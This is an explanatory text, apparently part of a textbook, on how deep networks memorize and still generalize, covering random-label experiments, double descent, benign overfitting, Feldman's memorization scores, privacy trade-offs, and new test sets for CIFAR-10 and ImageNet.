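In principle, a much smaller network can fit the same data. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs for n examples with d input values each. Their construction projects the inputs onto n different points on a line and places one hidden unit just before each point. Each unit outputs zero for every point to its left, so the leftmost unit's weight can set the first output, the next unit's weight can correct the second output without changing the first, and so on. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, this takes about 103,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as the networks in the table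 had.

### What the random labels rule out

Zhang and colleagues switched off regularization to test whether it kept ordinary networks from memorizing. Their ImageNet network normally used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images; weight decay, which penalizes large weights as ridge regression does; and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Its test accuracy was 77.8% with all three, 73.0% with augmentation alone, and 59.8% with none. Guessing would give 0.1%. Regularization didn't reliably prevent memorization. The network still learned 91.2% of the random labels with dropout and weight decay, although weight decay did stop AlexNet from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10.

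Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularization helps but is unlikely to be the fundamental reason why networks generalize. The ImageNet result supports this, although the 18-point loss in accuracy almost doubles the error rate, from 22% to 40%.

With the same network, training procedure and images, Inception's generalization gap on CIFAR-10 was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random labels. The number of weights, VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability can't explain this difference, though compressed size still could. The experiment shows that networks could memorize when the labels are true, but not whether they do.

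### Patterns before noise

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) compared how networks learn real data and noise. The researchers trained a network 100 times from different starting weights, each time for a single pass through the data. On real images, the network got many examples right in almost every run and others wrong in almost every run. Random images were all about equally hard, as one would expect if the network had to learn each one separately.

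In one experiment, researchers replaced 20% to 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the network had fit most of its training set, then fell as the network fit the wrong labels. The network first learned what the examples had in common and later memorized the exceptions.

*Memorization in deep learning* offers a reason for this order. Suppose 80 of 100 dog photographs are labeled "dog" and the other 20 are labeled at random. Early in training, the 80 all change the weights in much the same direction, while the changes from the other 20 point in different directions and partly cancel out. Once the network gets the 80 right, they hardly change the weights any more, and the other 20 determine what it learns next.

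Early stopping works well with noisy labels for this reason. Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from it on CIFAR-10 with true labels, presumably because there were few wrong labels to fit. On ImageNet without regularization, stopping at the best point would have raised accuracy from 59.8% to 63.2%, though this gain is slightly overstated because they used the test set to choose that point. Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout can considerably slow memorization of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. Regularization may therefore matter more than the random-label tests suggest, because it can slow memorization even when it can't prevent it.

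If networks trained on true labels learn patterns, separately trained networks should give similar answers, while networks that memorize have no shared pattern to make their answers match. Attri and Guth tested this in October 2026 in *Memorization in image classification*. They trained 20 copies of a network from different starting weights on CIFAR-10 with true labels, 20 with random labels and 20 with random pixels. The copies trained on true labels largely agreed on both training and test images. Those trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, they disagreed more as training continued, even as each became more confident in its own answers. Across different starting weights, these copies were equally likely to give a test image any of the ten labels.

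This is evidence against the idea that a memorizing network gives a new image the label of the most similar training image, using a similarity measure that all copies of the network share. An earlier study, *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019), summarized a similar finding as "one way to learn and N ways to memorize".

Attri and Guth also counted how many passes through the data a network needs to get 95% of its training set right. The number fell as the training set grew, even with random labels, where knowing one example's label doesn't help predict another's. It closely followed a + b/n, where n is the number of training examples. The constant a was about 10 for true labels, 35 for random labels and 29 for random pixels, while b was about 75,000 for all three.

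They call this counter-intuitive, but multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of images processed in training, an + b. This suggests that each example needs a fixed number of presentations and that b is a start-up period of about 590 training steps. A larger data set spreads that period over more examples, so it needs fewer passes. Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with larger data sets needing more passes, especially when they contained noise. They used different networks and trained until accuracy reached 100%. The results may differ because examples compete for room in a network that is close to its capacity, but neither study tests this.

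### Double descent

The U-shaped curve does not account for networks that fit their training data exactly and still predict well, so Belkin and colleagues extended it to include them. They trained a model on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, using a weighted sum of N random features, which are fixed wave-like functions of the image. As N grew, test error first fell and then rose, following the U-shaped curve. It peaked at N = 10,000, the interpolation threshold, where the model had just enough features to fit the training data exactly and had no predictive ability. Beyond that point, the error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U. This pattern of a fall, a rise and a second fall is called double descent.

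Beyond the threshold, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. More features give more solutions to choose from, so the smallest one gets smaller. In an example with ten data points, the size of the coefficients, adjusted for the number of features, fell from 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve became smoother. In a similar example from *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019), a polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, passes through every training point and still stays close to the true curve.

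Small coefficients can't fully explain low test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted the whole MNIST training set exactly with a minimum-norm solution that had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm to 390. The norm is useful for comparing solutions built from the same kind of features, as in Belkin and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't show which features are good.

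For a network with several outputs, Belkin and colleagues found the threshold near the number of examples multiplied by the number of classes. For 4,000 digits in ten classes, the threshold is about 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units. By the same rule, a network for ImageNet would need about a billion weights. But the network that learned 95% of the random labels on ImageNet was far smaller, so the number of weights is only a rough guide to the threshold.

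Nakkiran and colleagues replaced this count with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches nearly zero training error on average. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) sets out their hypothesis that raising the effective complexity lowers the test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of examples n. When it is close to n, raising it can lower or increase the test error. The hypothesis is informal because it doesn't define how close to n the complexity has to be for this second case to apply.

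Effective complexity depends on training time as well as size, so a peak in test error can also appear as training continues. OpenAI's *deep double descent*, a summary of the same research, reports peaks for several types of network, including transformers, which language models use. More data can also increase test error, because raising n can bring a large model back to its threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues found cases in which a model did worse on test data after training on four times as many examples.

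Double descent is easy to avoid in practice. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that it is most prominent with noisy labels and weaker with early stopping, and that extra data no longer did harm when training was stopped early. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak in test error generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Hardt and Recht point out that the error often falls steadily, and sometimes has several peaks.

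Double descent is also less surprising when complexity isn't measured by the number of weights. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses on new inputs and finds that larger networks don't necessarily compute more complex functions on those inputs. Double descent is compatible with the classical U-shaped curve because adding weights beyond the threshold doesn't have to add complexity.

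### The peak in linear regression

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the answer is a weighted sum of p independent features with variance 1, plus noise with variance 1, and the squares of the true weights add up to 4. The model is the least-squares fit, or the minimum-norm solution when many fits are exact. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculate its excess error, which is the expected squared error on new data minus the variance of the noise. With γ = p/n, it is

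$$\text{excess error} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } \gamma < 1 \\[2ex] 4\left(1-\dfrac{1}{\gamma}\right) + \dfrac{1}{\gamma-1} & \text{if } \gamma > 1 \end{cases}$$

The table applies the formula to 100 features. The last column shows the excess error of ridge regression with the best penalty for each n.

| Examples n | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error | With best ridge penalty |
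|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 91 | 0.36 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 1.7 |
| 111 | 0 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 4, and the fitted model does worse than that between 75 and 125 examples. Going from 50 examples to 91 more than triples the error, which returns to its level at 50 examples only at about 133. The formula is a limit for large n and p, and with only 100 features, the true values near the peak are somewhat higher.

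The bias arises because 50 examples can span only 50 of the 100 directions in feature space. The minimum-norm solution sets the weights in the other directions to zero, so it misses the part of the signal in those directions.

The variance depends on how much the training inputs vary in the directions they cover. If they vary by only 0.1 in some direction, noise of size 1 in the answers can change the weight for that direction by 10. New inputs typically vary by 1 in the same direction, so predictions for them can be off by 10. With 1,000 examples, the training inputs vary substantially in all 100 directions, and with 50 examples, they vary substantially in 50 directions and not at all in the rest. With about 100 examples, they vary in nearly every direction but only slightly in some, and the model still has to fit the noise there.

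Adding data makes the model worse between 50 and 91 examples because each new example is another equation that the solution must satisfy exactly. A ridge penalty removes this requirement, and with the best penalty the error in the table falls at every step. Hastie and colleagues prove that in this setting the best ridge penalty always beats exact fitting, and that for large samples cross-validation finds a penalty that performs as well as the best one.

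In this example, a model with more features than examples never reaches the lowest possible error, but it can when many features are noisy measurements of the same few hidden quantities. Each added feature then gives more information about those quantities, so the error can keep falling as p grows, and fitting the data exactly can be the best choice. Hastie and colleagues observe that this version resembles the behavior of neural networks, but caution that their features are fixed, whereas a network learns its features during training.

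### Where the fitted noise is stored

A model can fit noise with almost no increase in its error on new data if it can store the noise in a way that barely affects its predictions on new inputs. Researchers call this benign overfitting, although it is hardly overfitting by the definition used here, since the error on new data barely rises.

Consider a regression with 1,000 examples and noise of variance 1. Ten strong features with variance 1 carry the whole signal. The other 100,000 features are weak, each with variance 0.0001, and are unrelated to the answer. Together, the weak features act as a fingerprint of each example. The squares of one example's weak features add up to about 10. Multiplying the matching weak features of two different examples and adding up the products gives only about 0.03, positive or negative, because most of the products cancel out.

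The minimum-norm solution fits the strong features almost as ridge regression with a penalty of 10 would. It stores the remainder, mostly noise, in the weights of the weak features. The model returns this noise in full at a training example, where the fingerprint matches, but at a new input each stored piece shrinks to about 0.3% of its size and takes a random sign. A thousand such pieces add a variance of 1,000/100,000 = 0.01, and errors in the ten strong weights add about 10/1,000 = 0.01. The excess error is therefore about 0.02, even though the training error is zero. The combined spam filter, which looked up stored emails and used the word rule for everything else, worked in much the same way.

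This requires the signal to lie in few strong directions relative to n, with far more weak directions than n. The total variance of the weak features must also be small enough that the built-in penalty doesn't shrink the signal. With 1,000 weak features instead of 100,000, the model would be close to the interpolation threshold, and the noise would greatly increase its error on new data.

The image networks only partly met these conditions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, test error rose with the share of random labels, and in Arpit and colleagues' experiment, validation accuracy fell while the networks were fitting the noise. Fitting the wrong labels did some harm, but much less than one would expect from the classical curve.

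### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Some labels that no rule predicts are worth remembering. The past tense of "jump" follows a rule, but "went" has to be memorized. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study when one model can both learn a rule and memorize such exceptions. The inputs are random points in many dimensions. A hidden linear rule labels most of them +1 or −1, and a coin toss labels the rest, a share ε, which they call facts. The model isn't told which inputs are facts, so during training they are indistinguishable from noise. They differ from noise only in the scoring, which requires the model to return the right label for every fact as well as apply the rule to new inputs.

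A linear model can't do both well. If it matched the rule perfectly, it would get half the facts wrong. Kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training input, has more room. In this setting, the kernels they study behave like

$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

where ρ is 1 for two identical inputs and close to 0 for two different random ones. The linear term learns the rule. The squared term nearly vanishes between different inputs but not between an input and itself, so it acts as a fingerprint, like the weak features above, and can store the facts.

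For squared loss, Farné and colleagues derive the ideal size of the fingerprint:

$$\frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2} = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

When facts make up 10% of the training data, the ideal ratio is 0.94. A kernel with this ratio can fit the training data exactly, recall every fact and learn the rule as well as any kernel of this type can. If the ratio is smaller, the model needs a ridge penalty to learn the rule equally well, and the penalty makes it forget some of the facts. A kernel based on ReLU, a standard type of network unit, has this trade-off because its ratio is 0.36. If the ratio is larger, the model recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

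Even the ideal kernel learns the rule less well than the best possible method. With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, it gets 20.8% of new inputs wrong, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. The relative difference grows with more data. Once there is enough data, quadrupling the number of examples halves the kernel's error but cuts the best possible error to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match that faster rate and still recall the facts.

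They also ran the experiment on real photographs. The training set had 6,144 images from CIFAR-10, with true labels for cats and dogs and coin-toss labels for 1,228 automobiles. They trained a four-layer network, froze all but its final layer, and refitted that layer with different ridge penalties. The version with the lowest error on new cats and dogs still reproduced the label of every automobile. A two-layer network at its best setting failed to reproduce some of the automobile labels, and a network with random, untrained features failed to reproduce many of them.

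This test was easier than the theoretical one because the facts all involved images of automobiles, while the test images were all cats and dogs. The network could therefore store the facts in a part of its input space where the rule never applied. Labeling some of the cats and dogs by coin toss would have made the test harder.

### Grokking

The networks in Arpit and colleagues' experiments learned patterns first and memorized later, but on small arithmetic tables the order can be reversed. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of a table of division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps, while its accuracy on the other half remained very low. It took close to a million steps to get nearly all of the other half right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization grokking,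 and found that weight decay was especially effective at encouraging it.

Nanda and colleagues later worked out what a similar network computes when it learns addition modulo 113. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113, and combines two numbers using the identity

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and the matching one for the sine. It then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), summed over a few values of w. The score is highest when c equals a + b, give or take a multiple of 113, because whole turns around the circle don't change a cosine.

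The network built this mechanism gradually, while its test accuracy was still low. Accuracy jumped only later, when the network lost the answers it had memorized. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, helps explain the change. Memorizing each additional entry takes more weight, while the same trigonometric mechanism covers the whole table, so the penalty eventually favors the mechanism. Early stopping, which protects networks from noisy labels, would have ended these runs long before test accuracy jumped.

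## Experiments that remove single training examples

The random-label experiments leave open how much networks memorize when the labels are true. For a single training image, researchers can find out by removing it, training again and checking whether the network still gets it right. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this test into a definition. For a training procedure A, a training set S and its i-th example, the memorization score is

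$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where S^∖i is the training set without that example. The probabilities reflect the randomness in training, such as the starting weights. Suppose 98% of networks that train on a certain photograph label it correctly, and 18% of networks that train without it do. Its score is then 0.8. Feldman suggests calling a label memorized when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5. A typical photograph scores close to 0, because the rest of its class is enough to classify it.

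As with the lookup table, the average score is essentially the generalization gap, so a network with no training errors and a 25% error rate on new images has an average score of about 0.25. The average doesn't show whether the memorization helps.

### Why accuracy may require memorization

Work on benign overfitting shows that fitting noise can be harmless. Feldman goes further and claims that the most accurate learner has to memorize training examples, including some with wrong labels. His argument starts from the variety within each class. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from many angles and in many settings. A few of these kinds are common and a long tail of others is rare, so a training set contains many of the rare kinds only once.

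Suppose a training set has 50,000 images in ten classes. Rare kinds make up 20% of the source, and each has a frequency of 1/50,000, so a sample contains it once on average. There are 10,000 such kinds. The chance that a given one appears exactly once is

$$n\cdot\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

About 3,700 training images are therefore the only ones of their kind, and about 7.4% of new images belong to one of these kinds. If nothing else in the training set reveals their labels, a learner that fits the single images labels new images of the same kinds correctly. A learner that doesn't fit them has to guess among ten classes and is wrong 90% of the time, which lowers its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. Another 37% of the rare kinds don't appear in the sample, and both learners have to guess on those.

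Suppose the training set also contains 3,700 useless single images, such as photographs with no recognizable object, whose kinds will practically never come up again. A learner would skip these if it could identify them, but it has seen each kind, useful or useless, only once, so it can't use frequency to tell them apart. Fitting a useless image doesn't increase the expected error, while skipping a useful one adds 0.9/50,000, so the best policy is to fit them all.

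Fitting an image that is the only one of its kind still helps when some labels are wrong. If a random label replaces the true one in 20% of cases, the label on such an image is still right 82% of the time. Fitting it then beats guessing by 72 points instead of 90, so a learner that doesn't fit these images loses 5.3 points instead of 6.6. In a common kind, however, correctly labeled images outnumber a mislabeled one, and fitting the wrong label can do harm.

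Feldman's theorem generalizes the example. Each single image that a learner gets wrong adds at least τ₁ to its expected error, compared with the best possible learner:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared once. In a Zipf distribution, a standard model of long tails, the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. With ten classes, a model that does not fit these examples has an error about seven percentage points above the lowest possible error of about 15%. This increase nearly disappears if every kind is either common or far rarer than 1/n, because a single example of a kind is then almost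 certainly useless.

The theorem also explains why capacity bounds are a poor guide here. A bound that holds for every source must hold even when all the single examples are useless, so a developer who minimized such a bound would fit none of them.

The argument depends on a network's answer for an image it has fitted carrying over to other images of the same kind, a property Feldman calls coupling. Storing labels only for exact matches, as the combined spam filter did, would barely help with new images. Nearest-neighbor methods, which copy the label of the most similar training example, have coupling when each kind forms a tight cluster. Feldman also proves it for some linear classifiers with many input dimensions, but for deep networks he only argues that it is likely. Attri and Guth's experiments cast some doubt on this, because copies of a network that had memorized the same random labels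 disagreed about new images. Networks trained on true labels may behave differently, because they also learn which images are alike.

### Estimating the scores with thousands of networks

Retraining separately for each of 50,000 images would take millions of runs, because each score requires many repetitions. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated all the scores from the same few thousand runs:

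1. They trained a network on a random 70% of the training set.
2. They repeated this with new random subsets, 2,000 times for ImageNet and 4,000 times for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes.
3. For each training image, they took the share of correct answers among networks that had trained on it and subtracted the share among networks that had not.

With 2,000 runs, each image is in about 1,400 of the training subsets and missing from about 600, so the standard error of its score is at most about 0.024. The same runs give the influence of every training image on every test image, which is how much more often networks classify the test image correctly when they have trained on the other image than when they haven't.

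The estimates describe networks trained on 70% of the data, which have to memorize a little more than networks trained on all of it. On CIFAR-100, the networks trained on subsets had a test accuracy of 72.3%, and one trained on the full set had 75.9%. If all of them fit their training data almost perfectly, the average memorization score is about 0.28 for the networks trained on subsets and 0.24 for the one trained on the full set.

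Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut that takes much less computation, but it failed. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features and retrained only the last layer on each subset. Only 38 images then had a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. They conclude that most memorization happens before the last layer. The features had already been trained on the images that the subsets left out, so the shortcut did not really remove those images from training.

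### What the memorized images contribute

Images with scores near 0 looked typical of their class. Those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled, the mixture that Feldman's argument predicts. About 32% of ImageNet's training images (some 410,000) had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random set of the same size.

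The memorized images therefore helped more than average, but only by 0.8 points, even though they made up almost a third of the data. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of memorization, because removing an image takes away everything the network learned from it, including patterns it shares with other images.

If Feldman is right, some test images should depend on a single memorized training image of the same rare kind. To test this, Feldman and Zhang searched ImageNet for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an estimated influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 1,641 pairs involving 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended on only one training image. The two images in a pair usually looked very similar.

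These 1,462 images are 2.9% of the test set. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, so if 0.15 to 0.4 is typical, they would contribute roughly 0.4 to 1.2 points of accuracy in total. Influences below the threshold would add to this, but the directly detected effect is much smaller than the seven points in the Zipf example. That example is not a forecast for ImageNet, because nobody knows how many kinds ImageNet contains or how often each occurs.

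The effect looks larger on CIFAR-100, with 1,015 pairs. When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, whose accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. But they had selected the training images for their influence on these same test images, and fewer of them would have a counterpart in a fresh test set. CIFAR-100 also contains many near-duplicates, and pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Memorization helps with such test images, but this is weak evidence that it helps with new photographs.

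They found only 35 pairs in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. This fits the theory because the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

### Tests on language and tests that suppress memorization

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated the removal test on three language tasks. To avoid retraining for each example, they estimated the scores with influence functions, which use calculus to approximate the effect of giving one example slightly less weight. On film reviews, the share of positive phrases was 36% in the most memorized negative sentences, compared with 23% in all negative sentences. Removing the most memorized 30% of the training sentences lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. Removing memorized examples also did more harm than removing random ones in the other two tasks, which were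 judging whether one sentence follows from another and sorting questions by topic.

The difference is in the same direction as in the image results, but on film reviews it amounts to about 13 of 1,821 test sentences, averaged over five runs. Zheng and Jiang also froze most of their pretrained model to save computation, which may have limited how much it could memorize.

Arpit and colleagues found that dropout slows the memorization of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data, which seems to contradict Feldman. He replies that nearly all their regularized networks still fit the true training labels almost perfectly but reached a test accuracy of at most 78%, so by his definition they were still memorizing many labels.

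*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct way to suppress memorization. The researchers gave each training image a second, random label and added a small output layer to predict this label from the network's features. On ImageNet, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, although the rest of the network had trained only on the true labels. The features therefore identified many individual images. The researchers then penalized the network for features that made the random labels predictable.

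With the penalty, test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. When Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels after every pass, so that no layer could learn them, the gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered test accuracy. Part of that drop came from images that appear in both the training and test sets, since the drop was smaller on a version without these duplicates. On subsets of ImageNet, the penalty helped only when the subset was large. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorization helps when the training set has too few examples of each kind and hurts when it has enough, which is broadly what Feldman's theory predicts.

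The ImageNet gain doesn't show that a network can do without memorization. The penalty acted on the last layer's features, and the random labels became easier to predict from some of the earlier layers. Applying the penalty to all layers didn't improve test accuracy.

They also question what Feldman's score measures. On CIFAR-100, the score barely correlated with how well their added layer predicted an image's random label (r = 0.08). They argue that the score measures whether a network can generalize to an image from the rest of the data. For example, two near-identical images can both score close to 0 even if the network has stored both, because it could classify either one after training on the other. This is a fair objection to calling the score a measure of "memorization", but it doesn't undermine the long-tail argument, which concerns labels the network would get wrong without the example,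 not whether the network's features identify an image.

### How stable the scores are

An image's score depends on the training set and the network as well as the image itself. Feldman and Zhang found that different types of network with similar accuracy memorized largely the same CIFAR-100 images. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) re-estimated scores with 250 networks per setting and found larger changes. Images from the same ten classes had lower scores when the network learned only those classes than when it learned all 100. Deeper networks also had lower scores, though they overfit in these experiments. The 32% figure for ImageNet therefore describes one type of network trained in one way.

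Researchers still use the 2020 scores as a reference. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) compares them with a geometric measure of how well the training set covers the area around each image, and finds that well-covered images have lower scores, which supports the link between rarity and memorization. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that several substitutes that need less computation vary widely from run to run, especially for hard examples.

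*APEX* (2026) questions whether useful and useless examples are indistinguishable, citing evidence that valid but atypical examples and noisy ones behave differently during training. Feldman's proof assumes that a learner can judge a single example only by its frequency and the likely accuracy of its label. If training behavior reveals more, a learner could skip some useless examples without losing accuracy, so it would need to memorize less than the theorem suggests.

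Memorized examples may also be more useful than the pairs indicate. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model that has memorized rare features can handle combinations of them that never occurred in training. A search for similar pairs of images would miss this benefit.

### The cost of preventing memorization

Limiting memorization can help protect privacy. An attacker can sometimes work out from a model's answers whether a person's record was in the training data, and language models can reproduce memorized text, as the section on audits of generative models describes. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against such leaks. It requires that changing one training example raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε give stronger privacy.

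This guarantee limits memorization. If an image could belong to any of ten classes and nothing but its training label reveals which, a private learner predicts that label with probability at most e^ε/10 + δ. For ε = 1.8, that is about 60%, so the memorization score can't exceed about 0.5.

Feldman calculates how much this limit harms groups of different sizes. Each group in the table has its own Zipf distribution of kinds, in ten classes.

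| Training examples from the group | Kinds in the group | Lowest possible error | Error added by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The smaller group starts with a higher error and, under the same limit, loses more than twice as many points as the first group. A group with as many examples as the first but more variety loses about as much as the smaller group. Feldman cites experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which private training reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups. Hooker and colleagues found similarly uneven losses from compression, which shrinks a trained network to save memory and computation.

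Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, studied the standard private training method, which caps each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ordinary networks were about equally accurate on typical and atypical test images, while private ones did much worse on the atypical images. Their theory for small networks only compares upper limits on the two errors, which doesn't prove that the errors themselves differ. Their experiments used ε = 8, for which the formula above gives a limit far beyond 100%, so the privacy guarantee alone would have allowed full memorization. The loss of accuracy therefore came from the cap and the noise.

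Becker and colleagues found a similar harm without any privacy method. On a version of ImageNet in which many classes have few images, their penalty left the network unable to recognize those classes.

But memorization doesn't always help small groups. *Waterbirds* is a collection of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) reports that ordinary training produces higher memorization scores for the minority groups, such as waterbirds on land. A network that relies on the background can memorize the label of each exception without learning what distinguishes the birds. It then classifies the training photographs correctly but still fails on new photographs of waterbirds on land, because the memorized labels don't apply to them.

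Where memorization does help, Feldman suggests evening out the losses in accuracy by using weaker regularization, compression or privacy for the groups that lose most. Weaker privacy would put their members at greater risk of leaks. Collecting more data from those groups avoids that trade-off. In the table, going from 10,000 examples to 50,000 cuts the error added by the memorization limit from 3.5 points to 1.5 and the lowest possible error from 11.3% to 1.8%.

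## New test sets for existing models

Most of the test errors in the experiments so far come from public test sets that researchers have reused for years. Researchers used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to guide the design of thousands of models, so part of the models' reported accuracy could be an adaptivity gap, like the lucky score of the best of the 200 word rules. Researchers can check this by collecting new test cases and running the old models on them.

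### How far a reused test set can mislead

Suppose researchers fix k models in advance, test them all on the same n cases and report the best score. On average, that score overstates the winner's true accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}}$$

This is the union bound's penalty without the δ term. For 1,000 models and 10,000 test cases, it is 1.9 percentage points. The actual inflation is usually smaller, as it was for the word rules.

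*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this case with that of an experimenter who sees the scores of earlier models before designing the next one. The inflation can then be much larger. If a test has two equally common classes, someone can raise the score without looking at any of the images:

1. Submit 1,000 models that assign labels at random. Each gets about 50% of the 10,000 test images right, give or take half a point.
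2. Reverse the answers of every model that scored below 50%. The models are now right on 50.4% of the test images on average.
3. Combine them by majority vote and submit the result.

The combined model gets about 60% of the test images right because the small advantages add up, while the best of the 1,000 individual models would have scored only about 51.6%. On new images, the combined model still does no better than chance. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) credits an attack of this kind to Blum and Hardt and gives the inflation as on the order of √(k/n). Inflating a score by ten points without adapting to earlier scores would take at least e^200 models.

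The attack is weaker when there are more classes. Feldman et al. (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that with m classes, the main term in the worst-case bound on overfitting shrinks by a factor of about √m, ignoring logarithms. These results limit how much someone could inflate scores by deliberately overfitting to the test set, but they don't measure how much ordinary research inflates them.

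### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original images came from, and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team did the labeling, which paid students had done for the original images.

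For ImageNet, the researchers collected photographs that users had uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included original test images, so the researchers could estimate their selection frequencies too. They then picked ten new photographs per class, 10,000 in all, with a spread of frequencies similar to that of the original images, and removed mislabeled ones by hand.

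Let T be the old test set, drawn from a source P, and T′ the new one, drawn from P′. The rise in a model's error splits into three parts:

$$R_{T'}(f) - R_T(f) = [R_P(f) - R_T(f)] + [R_{P'}(f) - R_P(f)] + [R_{T'}(f) - R_{P'}(f)]$$

The difference between a model's accuracy on the original test set and on a new one combines the adaptivity gap, the effect of distribution shift and the sampling error of the new test set. The sampling error is small with 10,000 images, since a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most one percentage point either way.

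Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table lists some of the models and their ranks among all those tested.

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Rank, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 to 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 to 14 |
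| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 to 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 to 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 to 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 to 64 |

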